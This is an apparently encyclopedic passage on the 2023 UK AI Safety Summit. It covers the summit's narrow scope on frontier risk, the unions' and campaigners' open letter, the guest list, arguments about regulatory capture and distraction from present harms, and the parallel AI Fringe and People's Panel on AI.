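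UKTN quoted another definition, under which frontier AI meant foundation models that might be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety and global security. This definition specifies the type of harm, so discrimination could hardly count as a frontier risk. The government instead defined frontier AI by capability, which allowed bias in frontier models to fall within the scope, but it then largely excluded such bias by choosing only two risks.

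The shared vocabulary is limited evidence of the companies' influence. Officials acknowledged that they had built on definitions used by "various civil society and corporate actors". They had already written of "frontier systems" when they announced the summit on 7 June, a month before OpenAI's paper. They therefore did not take the word from that paper, though they may have picked it up in conversation with the laboratories that spring. The summit's definition imposed no duties, so the companies gained no legal exemption from it.

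People outside AI ethics research also complained about the scope, including Labour's shadow technology ministers and Allan Nixon of the think tank Onward, who had been a special adviser to the prime minister. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the risks to people who create intellectual property.

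### A limit of about 100, and 24 other events

The government planned to admit only about 100 people. Officials explained in the introduction document that they needed "a small and focused discussion". Camrose told UKTN that Bletchley Park was "quite small" and had forced the government to invite fewer people than it would have liked, although he thought this had also brought "focus and discipline". Clifford said in October that ministers, chief executives, academics and civil-society representatives would get roughly equal shares of the places.

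The two reasons are compatible, but the government had chosen the building, largely for its symbolism. About 150 people eventually attended, so the attendance limit was somewhat flexible.

Officials offered everyone else a series of preparatory events. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, held the first of four official events on 11 October, followed by the British Academy on 12 October, the trade association techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. The techUK meeting brought together more than 100 business leaders for two hours. The UK government counted 24 events, including meetings with chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks, and said that ministers had attended most of them. It described the programme as a "truly inclusive public dialogue". It listed no trade union or rights group among its partners, although charities took part.

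Officials promised that the outcomes of the four official events would feed directly into planning. But the UK government published the first day's programme on 16 October, before techUK and the Royal Society had held their events, so the outcomes could not have done much to shape it.

People at the events raised many of the harms that the summit had set aside. The government's summary mentions deepfakes and disinformation, discrimination, online fraud, autonomous weapons, and fears for jobs, especially in the creative industries. It also mentions regulatory capture, by which participants meant that complicated rules would burden start-ups more than the technology giants. Campaigners used the term to mean that AI companies were helping to write weak rules. Both groups feared that the largest companies would benefit, but they would have wanted opposite remedies.

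The summary is hard to use as evidence of what participants thought. Officials warned that any statement in it might come from several participants or just one, that it did not represent a consensus, and that nobody was required to support their claims. Yet they also reported that participants "broadly agreed" with the risks the summit was addressing.

One organiser, the British Academy (2023), published its own account of its event, which it described as a private roundtable. The accompanying note, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (British Academy, 2023), urged policymakers to consider near-term and medium-term risks alongside existential ones. It warned that focusing mainly on speculative, long-term risks might undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with the present ones. The government's summary includes the present risks but not this criticism of the summit's emphasis.

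Speakers at a pre-summit event at the Royal Society on 25 October were blunter, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Ben Brooks of Stability AI complained of a focus on "a small basket of speculative risks". His company also had a commercial reason to dislike talk of frontier danger, because it released its models openly and such talk often led to calls for restrictions on open models. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said that monopoly and the question of who would benefit from AI were not on the summit's agenda. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch and Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute were among those who raised the employment and human rights of people who label data for AI systems.

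At the end of the summary, officials said the government had already tried to address some of the main issues raised. They pointed to the planned AI Safety Institute, which would examine bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. They did not report any change to the summit's objectives.

### The scope loosens

The agenda widened during October but still covered only frontier AI. The programme of 16 October kept the two original risks and added sessions on unpredictable advances in AI and the integration of frontier AI into society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit's day one agenda revealed* (2023) reported that topics included election disruption, the erosion of social trust and worsening global inequality. These were close to the harms that officials had assigned to other forums three weeks earlier. Three days after the programme, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on the summit's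 draft joint statement, whose emphasis had shifted less. Britain wanted countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The discussion paper that the UK government released with Sunak's speech of 26 October gave societal harms much more space. It put them first, before misuse and loss of control, and covered the spread of false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. Officials explained that removing race or gender from training data generally does not cure bias, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details. They named recruitment, lending and healthcare as areas where biased decisions could have profound consequences. They also acknowledged that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and that some saw the whole discussion as a distraction from present harms. The outside reviewers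 ranged from Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who took catastrophic risk seriously, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

Officials suggested that discrimination could be seen as an alignment problem, because a biased system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This was a real attempt to connect the two traditions, but the argument fits only some cases, since an employer's software may dismiss workers exactly as the employer intended. The section on labour covered job losses and job creation but left out software that monitors, disciplines or sacks people, one of the trade unions' main concerns. The paper was also limited to general-purpose models and was not a statement of government policy.

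In the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the UK government promised that the summit would "also include discussions" on election disruption, bias, crime and online safety. A month earlier, in September, officials had said that bias was best handled elsewhere.

Sunak's speech was less alarming than many of the headlines about it. He said that extinction was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. The new AI Safety Institute, he said, would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme (UK government). But he ruled out rushing to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That reasoning applies better to a future superintelligence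 than to a recruitment tool already in use. He also listed "clamping down on benefit fraudsters" as a benefit of AI, though rights campaigners were worried about automated judgments of this kind about individuals.

American officials, meanwhile, made their unease public. ITPro Today reported that the summit had exposed diverging priorities between Downing Street and the White House. On 30 October, the White House issued an executive order covering bias and the displacement of workers as well as national security. In *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, Stickings (2023) quoted a White House official who said many people wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. The official said Vice President Harris would argue in London for also addressing harms "happening here and now". The two governments differed partly in emphasis, because the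 American order also contained measures against AI-designed biological weapons.

American pressure may have helped to widen the agenda, but the dates do not establish this. The session on society was in the programme two weeks before these remarks appeared in the press, and by then British critics had been complaining about the scope for three weeks. Private American lobbying could have come earlier. Officials added topics without withdrawing their original argument. When they updated the introduction document on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, it still listed two risks and referred misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums.

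## The open letter of 30 October 2023 and the guest list

### Who signed

On 30 October 2023, critics of the summit combined their complaints in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Three organisations coordinated it. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is the main federation of British unions, and at the time it had 48 member unions representing about 5.5 million workers. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI, and Open Rights Group campaigns for privacy and free expression online. The TUC published the full text, which is about 300 words long.

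More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, and the unions among them claimed by far the most members. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, the signatories included the AFL-CIO, a federation of 60 American unions with 12.5 million workers, the European Trade Union Confederation with 45 million, and the International Trade Union Confederation with 191 million. These figures overlap, because the AFL-CIO, like the TUC, belongs to the international confederation. A federation's signature shows what its leaders thought, and few of those 191 million people can have had a view on frontier AI. Individual British unions also signed, including Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists.

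The other signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Consumers International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Two individuals who signed had held posts on government advisory bodies. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers on AI strategy. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until ministers disbanded the board that September.

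Some reports overstated who had signed. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* named the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Council as signatories, but the organisers had claimed only "individuals associated to" these bodies. The difference matters because the Turing Institute had hosted one of the summit's official preparatory events and was about to attend the summit itself. If it had signed as an institution, it would have been denouncing a programme it had helped to run.

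### What the signatories claimed

The letter contains four separate claims:

- The government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and had involved civil society in a way that was "selective and limited".
- The agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks.
- The companies that built frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for them.
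- Tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The signatories cited present harms such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. In dismissal by algorithm, software tracks a worker's speed, ratings or location and cuts off their work with little or no human review. Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Police record more crime in places they patrol more heavily, so the forecasts can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods.

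Most of these are narrow systems of the kind the summit's scope left out, and they have little bearing on whether the risks it did cover were speculative. The signatories also wrote that a handful of large companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. This example is different because several of those companies made frontier models.

In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, policy manager Abby Burke added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". If so, the government was already causing some of the harms it was responsible for preventing. Ministers would have been more comfortable with a summit about American companies' future products than with one about their own departments. Burke did not say this was their motive, and nothing in the public record shows that it was.

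In 2023 it was fair to call scenarios in which AI escapes human control "speculation", but less fair to say that of misuse, since officials could already test whether a chatbot gave an attacker useful help. Some critics wanted to drop the subject of existential risk altogether, including the editors of *Nature*, who urged people that year to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That principle justifies some effort on a remote danger but does not settle how much, so it does not answer the signatories' complaint that the summit was too focused on such dangers.

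They gave no argument for the claim that work on present harms prepares governments for future ones, but it has some merit. A regulator with the power to inspect a hiring tool, a duty on companies to report failures and clear rules on liability would all help if a frontier model did something dangerous. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) suggest a less direct connection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch: violations of rights can weaken democracies, which may then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI.

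A government that handled biased lending well would still need specialists in extreme risks, because an equality regulator cannot test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed. They did not propose a law, a number of places or a list of organisations to invite. With two days to go, they had little chance of changing the guest list, and Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data was already looking past the summit to a "re-think" of how Britain and other countries made AI policy.

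### Who was on the guest list

For most of October, critics were arguing about a guest list that the government had not published. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) refused to name the attendees when journalists asked. *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (Byline Times, 2023) quotes the department's explanation that this was "entirely normal for summits of this nature". The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, as updated on 31 October, names 120 governments and organisations besides the UK.

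| Group on the list | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and civil-society bodies | 46 | 38% | Ada Lovelace Institute, Royal Society, RAND Corporation |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 | 33% | OpenAI, Palantir, techUK |
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | 23% | United States, China, Kenya |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 6% | OECD, UNESCO, Council of Europe |

The 120 on the list include no trade union, no consumer organisation, none of the three groups that coordinated the letter, and none of the human rights organisations that its organisers named in their press release. They do include two bodies that represent companies collectively, the trade association techUK and the Frontier Model Forum. Kate Bell of the TUC was plainly right about unions when she said that they and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation".

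Officials could have defended the guest list while the agenda was limited to weapons and loss of control, since unions have no special knowledge of either. That defence became weaker in mid-October, when they added a session on integrating frontier AI into society, because unions know something about how new technology affects people at work. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation that signed the letter, said workers needed to be involved "from day one" in any plan to spread AI across the economy.

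Some civil society groups were invited. The guest list included AI Now and Mozilla, which both signed the letter, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Algorithmic Justice League, known for its work on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, spoke on the second day about the few companies that control the data, chips and cloud computing on which large models depend, although Byline Times had expected that day's smaller meeting to exclude civil society.

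The letter's phrase "selective and limited" therefore fits the guest list better than some of the statements that accompanied the letter. Burke said the government had "excluded" those experiencing harm, along with other critical voices. The signatories wrote that the summit "marginalised" affected workers and communities, but Computer Weekly reported them as saying that these groups had no representation at all.

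A campaigner would not count all 46 bodies as civil society. Seventeen are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Matt Clifford chaired, is a government funding agency. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, which is listed separately among the companies. At least seven of the bodies, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, were best known in the field for working on catastrophic risk or funding such work. The company group also includes a non-profit research group, EleutherAI.

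Counting organisations also gives OpenAI and University College Cork the same weight, though few people would expect them to have had the same influence. Officials did not publish how many people each organisation sent or which sessions they joined. About 150 people attended, so most organisations can have sent only one or two.

Counting the guests also doesn't show whether any of them spoke from experience of being harmed. The Algorithmic Justice League may represent people whom facial recognition has misidentified, but inviting the organisation is different from inviting one of those people. Connected by Data tried something closer to that with a People's Panel of members of the public, which met outside the summit. Attendance did not guarantee that a subject would be discussed either. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended the summit, said in Scientific American's *AI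 Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out the harm done to data labellers.

### The officials' reply

At a hearing of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November, the Labour MP Dawn Butler told two of the summit's organisers that some organisations had felt left out. In the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Emran Mian of DSIT replied that some of the reporting had been "slightly overdone". In the same answer he called the split between present-day and existential concerns "massively oversold". He cited the published guest list, which he said did not favour groups interested in only one kind of risk, and noted that companies also worked on bias and transparency.

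Butler had asked about organisations that were left out, but Mian answered about the range of opinion among those on the list. He described the list accurately, since it includes well-known organisations from both traditions, but he did not mention unions or workers. When Butler asked about the government's work with outside bodies, he named the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, none of which represents employees or people harmed by automated decisions.

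Clifford replied more specifically to the charge that the summit ignored bias. He said researchers from the new AI Safety Institute had opened each roundtable with a presentation, and "contrary to reports about us excluding this topic" one of these was on bias and social harms. In a demonstration, they varied the hints about social class in a request for advice, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the person asking seemed to be working class. Clifford thought it was "semantics" whether to call this a safety question, and said most people in the room felt that developers needed to deal with it in the next generation of models.

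The demonstration disproves the claim that bias was absent from the summit. It also shows that the institute's staff could study a present harm with the same methods they used for dangerous capabilities, by changing one feature of a prompt and comparing the answers. But the demonstration was about a general-purpose chatbot, so it did not cover the letter's examples of dismissal, lending and policing. Mian acknowledged that much of the work behind the presentations had not been peer reviewed. When Butler asked whether the committee could see them, he said he would have to come back to her.

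Clifford also conceded more to the critics than Mian did. He told MPs that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk in particular, and that one of the big questions still unanswered was whether to treat bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects as safety issues.

### Regulatory capture

The signatories' remark about corporations seeking to shape the rules amounts to a mild charge of "regulatory capture", though they did not use that term. Others made the charge outright during the summit. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which was on the guest list, told Scientific American that a democratic process should be independent and "not an opportunity for capture by companies". Ciaran Martin argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety, but he accepted that some of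 the critics' concerns were legitimate.

Critics again used the term for two different fears. One was that companies were steering attention towards distant dangers so that governments would leave their current products alone. Burke told Byline Times that the companies had "a really vested interest in punting the discussions" into a theoretical future. Loi and colleagues later argued that talk of extinction costs the companies nothing, because they keep their profits if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it does not. A rule against biased lending, by contrast, would cost somebody money now.

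That reasoning fits talk about extinction better than it fits the testing the government wanted. Clifford pointed out to MPs that a company cannot sell a new model during the months it spends on safety testing. Strict testing for catastrophic risks would therefore directly hurt the leading developers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical assessment of the critics' case, adds that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms because these can damage their brands.

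The other fear, that strict rules would favour large companies over small ones, was strongest among developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. On 31 October, Mozilla published a separate letter calling for openness as well as safety. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that some smaller challengers were also asking governments to step in.

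The summit produced no binding rules. Companies agreed to let governments test their models, but Clifford said that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The summit therefore put no burden on small companies, though they also feared later legislation. The lack of binding rules suited large companies, but avoiding such rules had been government policy since March.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said it "set off red flags" for her that so many companies were willing to sign up to an approach based on risks. She wanted governments to start from people's rights instead. The companies' willingness suggests that the terms were light, but it does not show that they wrote the terms, since a company may also agree to something because it is sensible or because refusing would look bad.

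*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is the most systematic study of capture in AI policy, but it does not settle whether capture occurred at Bletchley. It identifies 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, and governments adopting the industry's framing of an issue, and looks for them in 100 news articles. Of the 75 Reuters stories in its main sample, 26 came from a five-month period around the UK summit, and these contained an average of about two mechanisms each.

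But that period also covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, so the average does not measure the summit itself. The coding also involved a lot of judgment. Two people coded each article separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final version. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers state that their results do not show any effect on what regulators decided.

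They also quote a strict definition of capture, in which agencies "consistently adopt" the policies that regulated companies favour. A single two-day meeting could hardly meet that definition. The evidence about Bletchley supports the smaller claim that the companies had far better access to the government than the people who signed the letter.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

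Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology and attended the summit, feared that its focus on frontier AI "might distract from the urgent need for policymakers and companies" to deal with harm that AI was already causing. She was one of the participants behind that week's civil-society communiqué.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits.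 A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read the existential-risk headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than other participants. The table shows the effect of those headlines in scale points.

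| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes a few false positives likely, so they also calculated stricter significance levels. By that standard, the headlines reliably made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would do. Participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them,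 whichever headlines they had read.

In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the stricter threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce this result. But only the second study had British participants, so there is less evidence about the public at issue in the Bletchley argument than the total of 10,800 participants suggests. The experiments also measured reactions to one short set of headlines, not to months of news coverage.

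There appears to have been no direct replication by late 2026. Related work fits the finding that people care more about harms close to home. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and found that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Some of the researchers worked for campaign organisations looking for messages that would engage people, so they were asking a different question from Hoes and Gilardi.

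The main criticism is that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point while accepting that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals.

This is a serious gap because a person can worry about extinction and biased lending at once, and rate both highly in a survey, but a government has limited staff, money and time for legislation. A two-day summit has even less time, so hours spent on bioweapons at Bletchley could not go to workplace surveillance, whatever the public thought about either.

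The summit itself displaced some discussion of present harms, as officials had intended. It is harder to establish whether it took anything away from work on those harms across government, because that depends on what ministers would have done without it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report the critics' view that debate about uncontrollable AI uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that would do more good elsewhere. In their review of 81 academic papers on existential risk, they found little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This gap in the literature does not show that anyone moved money or staff away from those subjects.

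*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical assessment, offers a more useful test. It argues that talk of existential risk could distract to some extent if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms. The British government's case met these conditions only in part. Officials were mostly concerned with models due within a year or so, and they had denied that they intended to play down everyday harms.

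The summit may even have helped the critics get press coverage. The organisers' log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the week from 30 October, including a Financial Times exclusive and the BBC's evening news. A 300-word letter about postcodes and predictive policing would probably not have reached that audience without a summit on catastrophic risk to object to.

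The best evidence that work on catastrophic risk displaced other AI work inside government is that ministers closed the ethics centre's advisory board in the same month that they renamed their AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The timing suggests a connection, and Lawrence, who had led the board, later signed the letter. But nothing published shows that ministers closed the board to make room for work on catastrophic risk.

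## The AI Fringe and the other parallel events, 30 October to 3 November 2023

Critics who had no place at Bletchley could take part in several other events that week. The main one, the AI Fringe, held five days of talks and panels at the British Library in London and further events in cities including Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. Its organisers ran it independently of the summit but presented it as a complement rather than a protest. The AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection and the online People's AI Summit were shorter and much more critical of the government.

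### Who ran the Fringe

The communications firm Milltown Partners organised the Fringe, according to the *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) of Gina Neff, who spoke at it. In *The first AI Fringe* (2023), Faculty, a British AI company, described itself as a founding partner of the event. Its cofounder Angie Ma said in the same article that the summit was right to focus on the most recent advances in AI, and that the Fringe would make room for people who could not fit into a government meeting. So at least one of the Fringe's founders did not share the critics' main objection to the summit. Faculty also named OpenAI as a business partner.

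*Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, the organisers' February 2024 paper, lists 24 partners. They ranged from Google DeepMind, Accenture and the law firm Clifford Chance to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Institute for the Future of Work. None was a trade union. The paper does not identify who paid for the week, so it is unclear which partners, if any, contributed money.

Many of the partners were also involved in the summit. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy and techUK had each hosted one of the government's four official preparatory events. At least seven partners attended the summit or were on its guest list, and the head of one chaired a summit roundtable on what national policymakers should do (Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*).

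Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened the Fringe on Monday 30 October. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she thanked Milltown Partners, called such events "absolutely crucial" to making sure that broader society was heard, and acknowledged that some of the risks of frontier AI were already causing harm. Ministers could cite the Fringe as evidence of openness without adding anyone to the guest list at Bletchley.

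### The five days

*AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) lists a theme for each day. Monday's was "AI for everyone". Harriet Harman, a Labour MP, joined a panel on how to stop AI from widening gaps in society. Neff reported that Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, spoke there about getting into the UK to take part and asked about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get visas. The Fringe was open to the public, but people had to be able to get there or watch online.

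On Tuesday, speakers discussed what AI safety means in practice. One panel looked at how established safety systems handle a broad range of risks, not only the most extreme ones. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt said of frontier models that "there is nothing at home in the circuits". Nick Clegg of Meta also spoke. Wednesday's sessions covered biology, climate, the creative industries and public involvement in decisions about AI.

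Thursday's subjects were work, safety, law and democracy. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which British regulators coordinate on technology, held a panel with officials from the competition, communications, financial and data protection regulators (DRCF, 2023). Under its white paper, the government was relying on these bodies to handle everyday harms. The sessions on work had ten speakers, including people from Lloyds Banking Group, the human resources institute CIPD and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023). None of the ten represented a trade union, so although the Fringe gave work far more time than the summit did, it partly repeated the omission that had angered the unions.

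Friday's sessions covered what should come next. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit, joined the closing panels with the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, and Labour's Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the 2024 election. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* also lists UK and US officials among that day's speakers.

### The People's Panel on AI

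Connected by Data, which helped coordinate the open letter, used the Fringe for an experiment in public deliberation. It brought a small group of ordinary people to London to watch the debate, question experts and make recommendations. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and a research programme called Accelerate, both connected with Cambridge, also contributed.

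The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for such exercises by lottery, wrote to an opt-in list of potential participants. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) explains that more than 490 expressed an interest and that the foundation drew a stratified random sample of 12. It chose them at random within a mix set in advance to balance gender, age, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. Twelve people met online on 25 October, and 11 completed the week. *Let's give people power over AI* (Tennison and Davies) recalls that their backgrounds included retired engineer, carer, civil servant and tearoom owner.

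The method produced a more varied group than most conference audiences, but all its members were volunteers from England, and the organisers did not select for experience of being harmed by AI. The panellists could speak as members of the public, but they were not chosen to represent the affected communities that the open letter demanded be included.

The panel spent four days in London. On Tuesday its members heard Clegg and Shadbolt, then talked with Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI. Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023) contrasts the panel with the government's preparatory events, which had involved few if any members of the public even though officials expressed concern about public scepticism in their summary of those events.

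On Wednesday members of the People's Panel on AI tried out AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists. At a Fringe session they asked whether the discussion should start from what is good for society instead of from the technology. Several were surprised that ChatGPT had no information about recent events and named Boris Johnson when asked who was prime minister (Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*). Tennison and Davies write that most members began the week afraid of AI and became more hopeful as they learned its limits. This is a fragile basis for hope because some of those limits were temporary, and chatbots now routinely look up current information.

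On Thursday, after sessions on work, the panel watched a recording of the summit's first closing plenary. They then questioned four experts, including Katie Arthur of DSIT, about the roles of government, industry and others (Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023)). Facilitators from the research company Hopkins Van Mil ran discussions throughout the week. The members spent Friday morning agreeing on seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out:

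1. a global governing body for AI, bringing together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions, using evidence from researchers, civil society and industry
3. work to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes, workplaces and communities
4. a safe transition for workers, with training that employers' contributions might fund
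5. a continuing national conversation on AI, including keeping the panel itself
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models

The flight recorder is the most specific of the seven recommendations. It would keep a protected record of a model's actions, which investigators could open after a failure without making a company's intellectual property public. It would work for a frontier model or for software that decides benefit claims. Several of the other recommendations are so general that a minister could accept them without changing any policy. In discussion, members asked for binding law with consequences for companies that broke it, but the recommendations do not mention penalties.

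The panel also reviewed the summit and the Fringe, and welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition that AI safety mattered. After a week of listening to both sides, its members did not treat present harms and catastrophic risk as competing subjects. They wanted to hear more about climate, the power of technologists and current harms, especially from social media, and about practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

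### How people judged the panel

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. On the Thursday, while the panel was still at work, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised the flexibility of the team and the members. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had feared that six weeks from design to delivery was too little time for proper deliberation. According to Connected by Data's (2024) account of a later discussion, she said she had kept to the principles of deliberation and was trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other work. Hopkins was judging her own project, and most of the other published praise came from people who had organised, funded or attended it.

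At the presentation on Friday, people from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google gave the first responses to the recommendations. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said it was the most important AI event of the week for him to attend, because the public had not been heard enough in the debate. Two members of the panel opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December. But Connected by Data reported no government reply to the recommendations in its bulletins up to the end of February 2024.

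The government also did not take on the panel, although the fifth recommendation had suggested that it should. The panel's members kept meeting monthly by Zoom. Connected by Data had not planned for these meetings and had agreed to support them only until the end of March (Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024)).

### Where the Fringe's contributors agreed and disagreed

In *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, separate editors summarised the views of academics, civil society, industry and the People's Panel. They warned that each chapter combined many opinions and should not be attributed to a single organisation. They did not count how many contributors held each view, so the comparison below is rough.

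| Subject | Academics | Civil society | Industry | People's Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Laws for specific uses, such as policing | New primary legislation and stronger powers for regulators | Rules for each context, made in close partnership with industry | Binding law with consequences |
| Work and skills | Training in responsible use | A bill on AI at work, and consultation of workers' representatives | Visas for skilled people and coordinated training | Retraining, perhaps funded by employers |
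| Data | Informed consent | Strong controls, and datasets that benefit the public | Wider access to public datasets, including those of the NHS and BBC | No abuse of personal data |
| Public involvement | A say in the design of technology | A role in policymaking and the AI Safety Institute | Ways for more people to take part and scrutinise AI | Citizens helping to make decisions |

All four groups wanted better education about AI and more public involvement. Civil society and industry both said regulators needed more resources and authority, and both wanted people to have a way to challenge AI decisions about them. Industry contributors did not want to guess at the rules, so they asked regulators to take the lead. This agreement makes it harder to describe the week as a contest between companies that opposed regulation and campaigners who wanted it.

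Civil society and industry contributors disagreed on what form regulation should take. Civil society contributors wrote that voluntary codes of the kind suggested at the summit did not make companies put safety first, and they wanted Parliament to give regulators powers to obtain information and enforce decisions. Industry contributors thought the white paper's reliance on existing regulators was broadly appropriate, and that the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation if people understood AI better. That would leave more of the burden on users, who cannot inspect the models used to make decisions about them, such as whether to refuse them a loan.

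The civil society chapter also criticised the new AI Safety Institute for its narrow focus on frontier models. It called for staff to examine AI in real settings such as hospitals, because many risks appear only when people use a system.

Industry contributors also argued that talk of exceptional future scenarios distracted from AI's present effects on people's lives. They asked the government to give priority to present concerns while still providing for existential risks. They had a commercial reason, since they believed that addressing present concerns would encourage people to adopt AI. Many businesses that sell or use AI evidently found warnings of catastrophe unhelpful, although critics had often claimed that such warnings served companies' interests.

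### The AI and Society Forum and the People's AI Summit

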